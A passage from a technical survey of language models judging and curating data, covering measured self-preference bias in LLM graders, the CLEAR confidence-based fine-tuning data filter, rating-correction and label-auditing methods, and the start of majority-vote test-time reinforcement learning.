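For each question $x$, the grader compares its own answer with a reference answer from another model. The analysis keeps only questions where the reference is better, according to an answer key or, for open-ended tasks, other language models. The researchers then look for a third model whose answer also loses to the same reference. If $v_{\text{own}}(x)$ is the probability that the grader votes for its own answer over the reference, and $v_{\text{other}}(x)$ the probability that it votes for the third model's answer over the reference, the excess preference for its own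 answer is

$$\Delta(x) = v_{\text{own}}(x) - v_{\text{other}}(x)$$

If several models gave a losing answer, the researchers average over those models. They then use a paired t-test to check whether the mean of $\Delta$ is above zero.

Without the subtraction, a grader that cannot judge at all can appear to favour its own answers. Suppose it always votes for the answer it sees first. Averaged over both orders, its own wrong answers get 50% of the vote, which earlier measures would count as strong self-preference. Another model's wrong answers also get 50%, so the excess is zero.

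The table shows some of the results. The excess is in percentage points.

| Grader | Questions | Vote for its own losing answer | Excess over other models' losing answers | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | +20.0 | yes |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 | yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 | yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH500 | 21.4% | −3.8 | no |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 35.5% | +0.3 | no |
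| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 43.5% | +22.9 | yes |
| GPT-4 | XSUM summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 | no |

According to the abstract, only 51% of "examples" in earlier findings remain significant. Each example is a combination of a grader and a dataset, not a single vote. In the published table, 28 of the 54 combinations (52%) have a significant excess.

According to the paper's introduction and conclusion, most of the measured self-preference is not real. On average, 89.6% of it also appears when the grader judges another model's losing answer, and only 10.4% exceeds this baseline. The abstract could suggest the opposite because it links the 89.6% to these surviving results.

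The 89.6% matches the average relative reduction across the 50 combinations that don't involve news summaries. The reduction exceeds 100% when a grader prefers other models' losing answers to its own, as with Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU (167%). These cases raise the average, so the 89.6% isn't strictly a share of the preference. Among the 28 combinations that stayed significant, the average reduction was about 75%, which left roughly a quarter of the original preference. A developer would therefore do better to look up the specific grader and task than to assume that a tenth of any measured preference is real.

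The main comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of authorship, because the other model's wrong answer may differ from the grader's. If the grader answered 40 and still judges that correct, it will choose 40 over 45 whoever wrote them. To address this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only other models' answers with the same mistake as the grader's. The results were consistent with the main ones but less precise. They support the view that some models favour their own text, although the evidence for the strongest graders comes from few mistakes, such as 20 questions for Qwen2.5 72B on MATH500.

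The negative results for GPT-4 come from the same kind of summaries on which Panickssery and colleagues had found self-preference. When a summary had lost to the reference, GPT-4 still voted for it 70% of the time if another model had written it, but only 47% of the time if GPT-4 had. The other models included Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, which are newer than GPT-4 and whose losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's. The result therefore weakens the case that GPT-4 favours itself, but doesn't show that it is biased against itself.

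Step-by-step reasoning was a less reliable remedy under this test. It reduced the excess for some graders but tended to increase it for the Qwen models and on MMLU. Reasoning can help a grader find its mistake and still leave or widen the gap between how it grades its own wrong answers and how it grades other models' wrong answers.

### Pairs of equally good answers

On open-ended tasks, researchers can also compare answers of about the same quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 requests from AlpacaEval. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers to the same request counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

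Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, in both orders. The researchers measured how often it chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a given answer both times when two other models had written the pair. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest preference for its own answers, choosing them in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, for a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference for other models' answers, choosing its own in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%, for a bias of −0.229. Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured those of others, and three showed no significant bias.

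Seven of the 20 models graded poorly in this test, picking the better answer less than 80% of the time when it was at least 2.5 points better. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, were close to guessing. Both are capable reasoning models, so the cause may be the prompt, which required a single-letter reply. Of the other 13 models, six favoured their own answers by more than 0.08, four favoured other models' answers by more than that, and three were in between. Neither the quality of a model's own answers nor its skill at picking the better answer predicted whether it would grade fairly.

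The weak point in Yang and colleagues' study is its definition of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini scored the same answer an average of 0.54 points apart, about twice the difference that the study treated as negligible. Three human experts agreed with the classification of pairs as equal or unequal in 79.8% of cases chosen to be difficult. A grader may also reward something that the two scoring models don't, such as brevity, and have written its own answer accordingly. It would then prefer its own answer because it applies a consistent standard, which isn't favouritism. The paper's breakdown by type of task is even less reliable, because the figures for one Qwen model are far too high to fit that model's overall bias.

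To reduce the bias, the researchers had the grader choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority of the five choices. Across four models that strongly preferred their own answers, this reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%. Most of that reduction came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The reduction for the other three averaged between 10% and 19%, depending on how the paper calculated its average. Asking for an explanation before the choice sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

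### Grading one requirement at a time

A grader can also check each answer against a list of yes-or-no requirements, called a rubric, without seeing a competing answer. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 graders on requirements that a program can check. In IFEval, a set of 541 prompts, these are instructions such as "no commas". For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the grader had to predict whether code would pass each test.

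The measure is a ratio of error rates. The numerator is the share of failed requirements that the grader wrongly marks as met in its own answers. The denominator is the same share in answers from other companies' models, averaged over those models. A ratio of 1 means the grader treats its own answers and the others equally. The table shows the largest grader from each company, and the last column replaces that grader's verdict with a majority vote of all five.

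| Grader | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench, vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Most ratios on IFEval were close to 1, and only two of the 12 graders had one significantly above it. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 was not significant (confidence interval 0.48 to 2.53). On LiveCodeBench, most graders were clearly more lenient with their own code, and GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass a failed test in its own code as in that of unrelated models. A grader can have a ratio of 20 and still catch most failures in its own code, if it almost never misses one in other models' code. GPT-5 was still the most accurate grader, with 97% of its verdicts correct.

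Part of the ratio arises because GPT-5's mistakes are hard to notice. The vote of five graders still wrongly passed GPT-5's failed tests about four times as often as those of unrelated models. GPT-5 has only one vote, so at least two other graders must have missed each of those failures. Pombal and colleagues also sorted the code by how accurately all 12 graders judged it. Within the two hardest groups, GPT-5's ratio was about 14, so difficulty explains some of the effect but far from all of it.

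This doesn't show whether GPT-5 favours its own code or repeats its own misunderstanding. A model that misreads a programming problem will write code for the wrong task, and may then misread the problem again and predict that the code passes. Results for related models suggest that such repeated errors matter. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had a ratio of 5.97 for its own code but 8.95 for GPT-5's. Since gpt-oss-120b didn't write GPT-5's code, its leniency towards that code must come from shared errors, a shared style or the difficulty of spotting GPT-5's mistakes.

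Some evidence suggests that recognition plays a part. The researchers asked the nine open graders which outputs they had written. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for their own outputs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. But recognition may not be the cause, because code that looks typical of a model may also contain its typical mistakes. A preference for predictable text can't fully explain the favouritism, since the ratio was still 1.48 among the quarter of outputs that the graders found most predictable.

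Self-preference also affected scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics that often require judgement. GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points out of 100 more than a majority vote of five graders did, after correcting for how strictly it grades in general. Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 extra points, while the Llama models did not strongly favour themselves. Four points could decide which of two leading models ranks higher. But the majority vote can be wrong, so some of the extra points may be deserved.

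Having several graders vote was the most effective remedy on LiveCodeBench, although it didn't remove the bias completely. The graders' accuracy mattered more than their number or the variety of companies they came from. On IFEval, removing requirements that graders often disagreed on also reduced the bias, but more reasoning did not. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched from its default setting to high reasoning effort, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63. The ratio can rise even when a grader makes fewer mistakes about its own work, if its mistakes about other models' work fall faster.

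Self-preference also depends on the grading format. On IFEval, it was much stronger when graders compared two answers than when they checked one answer against a rubric. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers in Yang and colleagues' comparisons but was lenient with its own code on LiveCodeBench. A single self-preference score for a model is therefore of little use without the task and the format.

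### When a wrong grade looks confident

If a grader prefers its own answer because that answer is better, the grade is correct and deserves high confidence. The preference is most dangerous for a confidence score when it comes from a mistaken belief, because the grader then tends to make the same error each time. Agreement between repeated grades cannot reveal a consistent error, and the model's assessment of its own confidence often misses it.

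A grader's favouritism towards its own text has a less predictable effect. Suppose a grader would pass a wrong answer in 50% of samples if another model had written it, but passes it in 70% because the answer is its own. Five samples will then all pass it only 17% of the time ($0.7^5$), so they will usually disagree, which signals some doubt. If a mistaken belief makes the grader pass the answer in 98% of samples, all five will pass it 90% of the time. An excess of about 20 percentage points, as in the largest of Roytburg and colleagues' results, can therefore change the verdict without making it look certain.

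A model that strongly favours its own answers can still appear confident. Yang and colleagues counted only choices that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers. LongCat chose its own answer in both orders in 74% of pairs of equally good answers. A user who swaps the order to check for doubt would have accepted all those choices as confident.

The spread of the votes doesn't reveal favouritism either. Roytburg and colleagues measured it with entropy, which for two options is

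$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy of the graders' votes was about the same whether they judged their own losing answers or another model's. The researchers take this as a sign that the votes result from uncertainty rather than favouritism. But entropy doesn't depend on which option is ahead. If a grader votes for another model's wrong answer with a probability of 0.4 and for its own wrong answer with a probability of 0.6, the entropy is 0.97 bits in both cases, although the verdict changes from right to wrong. A confidence score based on the spread of the votes would therefore be the same for both verdicts.

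Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rate the same work more leniently when it appears as their own earlier turn in a conversation than when a user presents it.

These studies did not test BSDetector or similar scores on the different kinds of error, so a developer who wants a model to grade itself has to run that test. It needs only questions with known answers and black-box access. The developer collects the model's wrong answers and other models' versions of the same wrong answers. The model grades both sets in new conversations, several times each, and the developer compares the pass rates and confidence scores. If the model passes both sets equally often and with high confidence, the problem is a mistaken belief. A grader that doesn't share the belief, a web search or a program that runs the code may catch the error, but hiding who wrote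 the answer will not. If the model passes only its own versions, another model should do the grading, even if it is no more accurate overall.

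## CLEAR: filtering and correcting fine-tuning data with the model's own confidence

Fine-tuning data often contains responses that are wrong, badly written or attached to the wrong prompt. CLEAR (Confidence-based LLM Evaluation And Rectification) uses BSDetector scores to find such responses, then deletes some and replaces others. *Automated Data Curation for Robust Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chen and Mueller, 2024) presents CLEAR as a method for specialised tasks that even the best models do badly. The model being fine-tuned therefore assesses the data itself, without help from a stronger model.

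### How CLEAR filters and corrects

The data set consists of prompts $x_i$ with responses $y_i$. Before any fine-tuning, the model scores each existing response with BSDetector, which combines the response's agreement with new samples and the model's own verdict. CLEAR keeps the examples whose score $c_i$ exceeds a threshold $\gamma$:

$$F = \{(x_i, y_i) : c_i > \gamma\}$$

In the experiments, $\gamma$ is the median score, so filtering removes half of the data. The developer fine-tunes the model on the other half and can skip the correction step.

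In the correction stage, the fine-tuned model writes a new response to each prompt. The untuned model compares the old and new responses and picks the better one or declares a tie, and BSDetector gives this choice a confidence score. The new response replaces the old one if the confidence that it is better exceeds 0.8. The developer then fine-tunes again on the high-scoring originals and the replacements. With BSDetector's usual five samples and two follow-up questions, filtering takes seven model calls per example and correction adds nine.

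Chen and Mueller show what happened to three examples from DROP-N, one of their test sets.

| Score of the existing response | Confidence that the new response is better | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | not needed | kept |
| 0.41 | 0.82 | replaced |
| 0.03 | 0.21 | removed |

CLEAR replaces a low-scoring response if the confidence that a new response is better is high enough, and otherwise removes the example. On another dataset, SQuAD-N, it replaced a response that had scored 0.29 because this confidence was 0.91. It removed an example that had scored 0.31 because the confidence was only 0.42.

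Under these rules, CLEAR removes a correct response that falls below the median even if the untuned model confidently rates it above the alternative, because only a new response can bring a prompt back. CLEAR also removes the example if the fine-tuned model generates the original response again, since the comparison is then a tie. It would be easy to restore the original whenever the untuned model confidently rates it higher.

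### Accuracy after cleaning

Chen and Mueller used three data sets and corrupted 20% of the training responses in each, but none of the test responses. SQuAD-N contains questions whose answers are short passages from Wikipedia articles. DROP-N also contains questions about a text, but answering them requires steps such as counting or adding. In both, they replaced the corrupted responses with random sentences from the text. In Email-N, the correct response depends on an email's length and on which of seven themes it belongs to, and they swapped responses between emails.

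They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on their own hardware. The table shows the percentage of test responses that exactly matched the reference.

| Model | Data set | No fine-tuning | All data | After filtering | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | SQuAD-N | 66.7 | 64.5 | 81.5 | 81.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | DROP-N | 33.4 | 56.8 | 71.7 | 73.0 |
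| GPT-3.5 | Email-N | 23.3 | 43.0 | 46.7 | 56.3 |
| Llama 2 | SQuAD-N | 51.9 | 49.9 | 59.9 | 71.4 |
| Llama 2 | DROP-N | 16.8 | 44.7 | 47.4 | 50.5 |
| Llama 2 | Email-N | 3.5 | 50.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 |

On SQuAD-N, fine-tuning on the corrupted data made both models slightly worse, but fine-tuning on the filtered data made them better than they were without fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on the corrected data also beat GPT-4 with three examples in its prompt. GPT-4 scored 80.1% on SQuAD-N, 46.1% on DROP-N and 49.8% on Email-N.

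Filtering tended to help most where the untuned model could already do much of the task. GPT-3.5 gained 17 points on SQuAD-N, while Llama 2, which got only 3.5% of the Email-N responses right before fine-tuning, lost a point on that task. This is plausible, because a model that can't do a task has little basis for recognising a wrong response to it. The pattern would limit CLEAR's usefulness, since the method is aimed at tasks that models do badly, but six results from two models are too few to establish it.

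Correction helped a lot in some cases and hardly at all in others. The paper doesn't report how many responses CLEAR replaced, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better responses rather than more examples. It also doesn't report the AUROC of the scores, which would have been easy to compute because the researchers knew which responses they had corrupted. A comparison with a model trained only on the 80% of examples left intact would have shown how much of the damage CLEAR repairs.

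### What a random half achieves

Only 20 of every 100 examples are bad, so dropping half the data removes 30 of the 80 good examples (37.5%) even if the confidence score is perfect, and an imperfect score removes more good ones.

To test whether the scores matter, Chen and Mueller also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on a random half of the data. For a third version, they had GPT-3.5 rate each response directly from 1 to 5 and dropped the half with the lowest ratings.

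| Data set | All data | Random half | Best half by direct rating | Best half by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-N | 64.5 | 62.9 | 78.4 | 81.5 |
| DROP-N | 56.8 | 65.2 | 73.0 | 71.7 |
| Email-N | 43.0 | 43.0 | 39.7 | 46.7 |

On DROP-N, dropping a random half of the training data raised accuracy by 8.4 points, more than half of the 14.9 points gained by filtering on confidence. Cleaner data can't explain this gain, because a random half is no cleaner than the whole. The model may have learned less from the errors because it trained for fewer steps, or the result may vary from one training run to the next. It's hard to tell which, because OpenAI doesn't disclose the algorithm behind its API and the paper gives a single result for each setting. If chance can move accuracy by eight points, most of the smaller differences in these tables mean little. *Data filtering methods for training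 language models* (2026) uses random removal as the baseline for filters. Against that baseline, confidence filtering gained 18.6 points on SQuAD-N, 6.5 on DROP-N and 3.7 on Email-N.

The advantage of confidence over direct rating is also uncertain. On DROP-N, confidence was 1.3 points behind, although Chen and Mueller write that it matches or exceeds direct rating on all three sets. The DROP-N percentages are consistent with a test set of 1,000 questions, so the gap would be about 13 answers and could be chance. On Email-N, the fine-tuned models' percentages are consistent with a test set of 300 emails, so confidence's seven-point lead would be 21 emails. Direct rating takes one call per example instead of seven, so a developer with a large data set might try it first.

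### When the untuned model writes the replacements

The fine-tuned model has to write the new responses. When the untuned GPT-3.5 wrote them instead, final accuracy was 77.8% on SQuAD-N, 63.0% on DROP-N and 6.0% on Email-N. All three figures are lower than with filtering alone, and the Email-N figure is also lower than GPT-3.5's accuracy before any fine-tuning.

On Email-N, the responses were still in the required format, but they were wrong because the correct response follows conventions specific to that data set, which the untuned model doesn't know. The judge was prompted to choose the more accurate, complete and relevant response, and a response can seem better on all three counts while breaking those conventions. The threshold of 0.8 didn't prevent these errors because the judge was confident about these choices too.

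Here the untuned GPT-3.5 both wrote and judged the replacements, so it may have favoured its own text or made the same mistake about the task twice. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Having the fine-tuned model write the responses helps in either case, because its responses already follow the data's conventions.

### Correct examples that the model doesn't expect

A BSDetector score for an existing response measures how well that response agrees with the model, so it is low by definition for a response that teaches the model something new.

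Suppose a dishwasher manufacturer has 1,000 questions with answers from its support staff. One correct answer says that error code 31 means a blocked drain filter. The manual was not in the untuned model's training data, so the model's five samples all name other causes, and it replies "not sure" to both follow-up questions. With agreement weighted at 0.7 and the verdict at 0.3, the score is $0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$. Another answer wrongly says that customers must rinse dishes before loading them. If the model's samples and verdict repeat this common mistake, the answer scores 1. The table shows how a cut at the median changes an invented mix of such cases, assuming that tiny score differences decide which high-scoring answers fall below the median.

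| Answer in the data set | Examples | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and the model agrees | 600 | about 1 | 462 |
| Right, but new to the model | 200 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Wrong, and the model disagrees | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, but the model agrees | 50 | about 1 | 38 |

The share of right answers rises from 80% to 92%, but the model learns no new facts about the product from the remaining data. A cut at 0.10 would be better in both respects, because it would remove only the 150 obvious errors. Of the 850 answers left, 94% would be right, including all the ones with facts new to the model. Real scores overlap more than this, so a developer would have to check some low-scoring examples by hand to find a good threshold.

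Correction doesn't recover the error codes, because the fine-tuned model wasn't trained on them either and has to guess. If the untuned model rates the guess as convincing, CLEAR adds a false answer to the data. Otherwise, it removes the question.

The random sentences and swapped emails in CLEAR's experiments were mostly easy to distinguish from correct responses. Real annotators make more plausible mistakes, some of which the model also makes. *AutoDataBench* (2026) still plants its errors, but they include correctly formatted tool calls that don't do what the user asked. A model has to find these errors and build a training set of up to 16,000 examples.

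Cleanlab, the company where Chen and Mueller developed BSDetector, has a tutorial called *Discover Bad Data/Responses in any LLM/Human-Written Dataset*. It applies the company's commercial scoring service to part of Dolly, a set of responses written by people. The lowest score, 0.05, went to the answer that Santos Dumont invented the airplane, which many Brazilians would defend. The next lowest, 0.06, went to the answer that the world celebrates Hindi Diwas on January 10. World Hindi Day is on that date, while India's own Hindi Diwas is in September. The plainly false answer that Rio de Janeiro is the capital of Brazil scored 0.42, so someone who deleted the lowest-scoring answers first would lose a disputed answer and a defensible one well before reaching it. Other low scores did point to real errors, such as a cockroach listed among the reptiles.

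A developer can measure this kind of loss by planting examples that are known to be right but unusual. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) tested a filter for the much larger datasets used in initial training this way, by inserting made-up technical terms into ordinary passages of 512 tokens. The filter kept every passage with six terms but discarded a third of those with nine. The same test for CLEAR would use real facts from the developer's field.

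### Correcting the ratings

Developers who have a model rate their data directly face a similar problem, because the ratings contain errors. Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, give an example in which GPT-4 gave the top rating of 5 to a response saying that Donald Trump had not been shot in 2024, while a human gave it a 1. Their method, DS2, estimates how often a model makes each kind of rating error and corrects some of the ratings without human labels.

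Let $y$ be an example's true rating and $\tilde y$ the one the model gave. The errors form a matrix with the entries

$$T_{ij} = \Pr(\tilde y = j \mid y = i)$$

To estimate it, Pang and colleagues assume that examples with very similar embeddings deserve the same rating. If the model rates such neighbours differently, at least one rating must be wrong, and the frequency of each pattern of disagreement allows the program to solve for both $T$ and the distribution of true ratings. Bayes' rule then gives the number of wrong ratings among the $N_i$ examples rated $i$:

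$$\tilde N_i = N_i\left(1 - \frac{\Pr(\tilde y = i \mid y = i)\,\Pr(y = i)}{\Pr(\tilde y = i)}\right)$$

Suppose the model rates 10% of all examples 5, only 8% should be rated 5, and the model gives a 5 to 90% of those. Then $0.9 \times 0.08 / 0.10 = 72\%$ of the 5s are right, and 280 of every 1,000 are wrong. The program picks the 280 whose ratings agree least with those of similar examples, and replaces each rating with one based on those similar examples. Among examples with the same corrected rating, it first selects those that least resemble the rest of the data.

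The researchers used this to choose 10,000 of 300,000 examples and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on them. The table shows the average score on five benchmarks. In both columns, the selection included the preference for unusual examples.

| Model that rated the data | Original ratings | Corrected ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.2 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.2 | 61.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.7 | 61.1 |

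Training on all 300,000 examples gave a score of 57.7, and training on a random 10,000 gave 57.4. Correcting the ratings therefore raised the score by about a point, and most of the data was redundant.

The assumption about neighbours is weakest for factual answers. "The capital is Sydney" and "The capital is Canberra" have similar embeddings but deserve opposite ratings. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that correctness matters less because their ratings also cover qualities such as rarity and informativeness, though it matters most for a set of support answers. Neighbours also can't correct a gap in the model's knowledge that affects all of them, such as events after its training. And because rarity only breaks ties between equal ratings, an unusual example that the model underrates may still be dropped.

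### Seeking out low confidence

Cai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Confidence Gold*, keep the low-confidence examples that CLEAR would tend to drop. They sort the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca data set into clusters by topic and train a small classifier to recognise the clusters, using the most typical examples from each. They stop the training early, then select about 6,000 examples whose cluster the classifier predicts with low confidence.

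Mistral 7B fine-tuned on this selection scored 5.09 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 4.31 for 6,000 random examples and 4.02 for the full data. Its average on four other benchmarks was 53.7, compared with 51.9 for the random examples and 50.9 for the full data. The results for Llama 3 also favour the method, but its random-baseline scores on the four benchmarks are identical to Mistral's, apparently because of a copying error. A looser threshold that admitted 9,000 examples gave much worse results, which Cai and colleagues attribute to noise.

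This doesn't contradict CLEAR, because the two methods measure different things. The classifier's confidence reflects an example's topic, not whether the response is correct, so a false answer to an unusual question is as likely to be selected as a true one.

*TailSFT* (2026) is closer to the opposite of CLEAR because it gives less weight to examples that the model already fits. In two domains, this nearly always preserved or improved the chance that at least one of 16 attempts at a problem succeeded, but slightly lowered the success rate of single attempts. A developer who needs one reliable answer might accept CLEAR's preference for familiar examples. That preference makes less sense if the model is supposed to solve new kinds of problems.

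Hard examples can do harm even when their labels are right. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found that performance fell when a model was trained on examples with a high loss, meaning that it gave the preferred response too little probability. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help, as it should have if wrong labels were the reason. The paper's remedy is still to remove the difficult examples. So removing low-confidence examples can improve a model even if most of them are correct, and better accuracy after filtering doesn't prove that the filter found errors.

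The average can also hide what the model failed to learn. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) lists five reasons why models don't learn some of their training examples, including conflicts with what they learned earlier and too little training on rare patterns. CLEAR would tend to give examples of these two kinds low scores. The model might learn them with more training, but not if CLEAR deletes them.

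### Repairing instead of deleting

*Cure-SFT* (ICML 2026) handles redundant and defective examples separately. It first removes some of the examples that resemble each other. Teacher models then sort the rest into good, useless and fixable, and repair specific flaws in the fixable ones while keeping the valid parts. Training on 10% of the data, processed this way, gave better results than training on all of it, and also beat methods that only select or only rewrite examples. Unlike CLEAR, Cure-SFT relies on teacher models to diagnose examples, so its results can't show how well a model can clean its own data.

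*ROBUSTFT* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) does let the model clean its own data, but has it reason more before deciding. The model answers each question once directly and once after several rounds of reasoning and self-criticism. If these two answers and the existing response don't all agree, the model writes a new response with the help of similar examples that passed this check. The program keeps only the half of these new responses with the highest token probabilities, which requires more than black-box access.

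The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. Without fine-tuning, it scored 65.3%.

| Wrong responses in the training data | No cleaning | Model picks the examples itself | RobustFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 59.5 | 59.1 | 68.2 |
| 50% | 47.5 | 53.4 | 68.0 |
| 70% | 37.3 | 44.0 | 67.6 |

Simple selection by the model helped little or not at all at 30% noise and left accuracy far below the untuned model's at every noise level. RobustFT avoided this damage but improved on the untuned model by only about three points. Without its step that keeps the more confident half of the corrections, accuracy at the lowest noise level was 65.7%, almost the same as before fine-tuning. Most of the benefit therefore depended on discarding the less confident corrections.

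What counts as an error is less clear for tasks such as recognising emotions. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (Chochlakis, Wu et al., 2025) puts an example and its label in the prompt, then asks the model to label that same example. The model could copy the label, so a different answer is taken as a sign that the original is unreasonable, and the new label replaces it instead of the example being discarded. People often disagree about emotions for good reasons, so this may also replace valid minority labels with the model's.

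### Finding wrong labels in benchmarks

Model confidence can also reveal errors in test sets, where wrong labels can make a good model score worse than it should. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had four language models label 640 examples from four data sets by whether one text was factually consistent with another. When the models' combined prediction differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the example again without seeing either label.

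The models disagreed with 28% of the original labels on average, and a little under half of those labels were wrong. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the labels they disagreed with were wrong. That is accurate enough to decide which labels people should check first, but automatically deleting labels at this threshold could still remove up to one correct label for every two wrong ones.

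The researchers also fine-tuned a small model on data from the same sources. Removing or reversing the labels that the language models confidently contradicted improved its performance by up to 4%, while doing the same to random examples did not. When confidence was high, reversing labels worked better than removing them. These tasks have only two labels, so a wrong label has only one possible correction, whereas CLEAR has to find a correct response among many.

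With the corrected labels, GPT-4 rose from third to first among nine models, and a small fine-tuned model fell from second to eighth. The size of the shift is uncertain, because the experts reviewed only labels that the language models had contradicted. If the models made the same error as the original annotators, the wrong label stayed in the test set and counted as correct.

In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) avoided this limitation by having people check every example. They reviewed 375 examples from two data sets that pair English sentences with formal logic translations, and found that about 42% of the reference formulas were wrong. With corrected formulas, the measured accuracy of Gemma 4 31B on FOLIO rose from 50.9% to 74.2%.

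They then tested how much of this work a model could save. Gemma called only about 3% of the correct FOLIO formulas wrong, so the formulas it flagged were a good guide for reviewers. When people checked the flagged examples first, FOLIO reached 90% accuracy after they had reviewed less than 20% of it. In random order, they had to review over 76% to reach the same accuracy. FOLIO started at 57.5%, and correcting a fifth of it by hand would raise that to 77.5% at most, so the rest of the gain must have come from formulas that the model rewrote and nobody checked.

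A model can also miss errors because it doesn't know enough to object. In *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026), a model checked 500 Amazon listings for wrong brand names. It found 84% of the wrong names, and 83% of its objections were justified. Most of its mistakes came from accepting unfamiliar publishers as plausible. Unfamiliar answers scored low in the dishwasher example because the model's samples differed from them, but here the model gave only a verdict. The kind of error a developer gets may therefore depend on how much weight the score gives to agreement with the samples and how much to the model's verdict.

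Using several models reduces the dependence on what any one of them knows. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, flag a label only if two models both contradict it with high confidence, which they compute from the models' internal scores. But several models can still be wrong together. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) compared models' labels for laboratory tests with existing databases. The models' consensus exposed a likely error in one database record, but in another record the database was right. The test in that record used a living organism, a category the models had often confused with cell lines.

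Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, have a way to separate hard questions from mislabelled ones. They collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks and described the chance that model $m$ matches the label of question $i$ as

$$P_{im} = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\bigl(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\bigr)$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the question's difficulty and $a_i$ is how sharply the question separates weak from strong models. The function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1, so the chance of matching the label moves from $c_i$ for very weak models to $d_i$ for very strong ones. The program fits the curve to each question twice, once with $d_i = 1$ and once with $d_i = 0$. If the second curve fits better, stronger models are less likely to match the label, which suggests the label is wrong.

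For instance, weak models might match the correct label on a hard question 25% of the time, and strong models 80%. On a mislabelled question, the figures might be 40% and 5%. Low confidence from a single model would look much the same in both cases.

GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the 200 questions with the strongest signal to be mislabelled. It reached its verdicts by weighing the judgements of several strong models, so errors common to strong models could be counted as mistakes in the benchmark. Many of the wrong labels Land and Bikel examined came from automatic labelling rules or from older data sets that later benchmarks had copied. The method also needs some models that know the answer. If none of the 114 models had seen the dishwasher manual, the stronger ones would do no better on the error codes than the weaker ones, and the curve couldn't show whether the support staff were right.

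## Training a model on its own majority answers

CLEAR uses a model's confidence to choose which existing responses to train it on, whereas majority-vote training needs no existing responses. The model answers each question many times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Reinforcement learning then rewards the samples that match this label, which makes them more likely.

### From a vote to a reward

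Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning in *TTRL*. The name reflects the fact that the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. It answers each question 64 times, the program counts the votes, and training then uses 32 of the 64 responses. If $a_j$ is the answer in sample $j$ and $\hat a$ the most common answer, the reward and the resulting training signal (the "advantage") are

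$$r_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = \hat a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad A_j = r_j - \bar r$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward for that question. Training raises the probability of samples with a positive $A_j$ and lowers the probability of the rest. Many versions also divide $A_j$ by the standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose five of eight samples answer 12. The average reward is 0.625, so each of the five gets an advantage of +0.375 and each of the other three gets −0.625. An answer key that lists 12 would give the same numbers. But if the right answer is 15 and one of the three samples gave it, training makes that correct response less likely. If all eight samples agree, every advantage is 0, so the vote provides no training signal.

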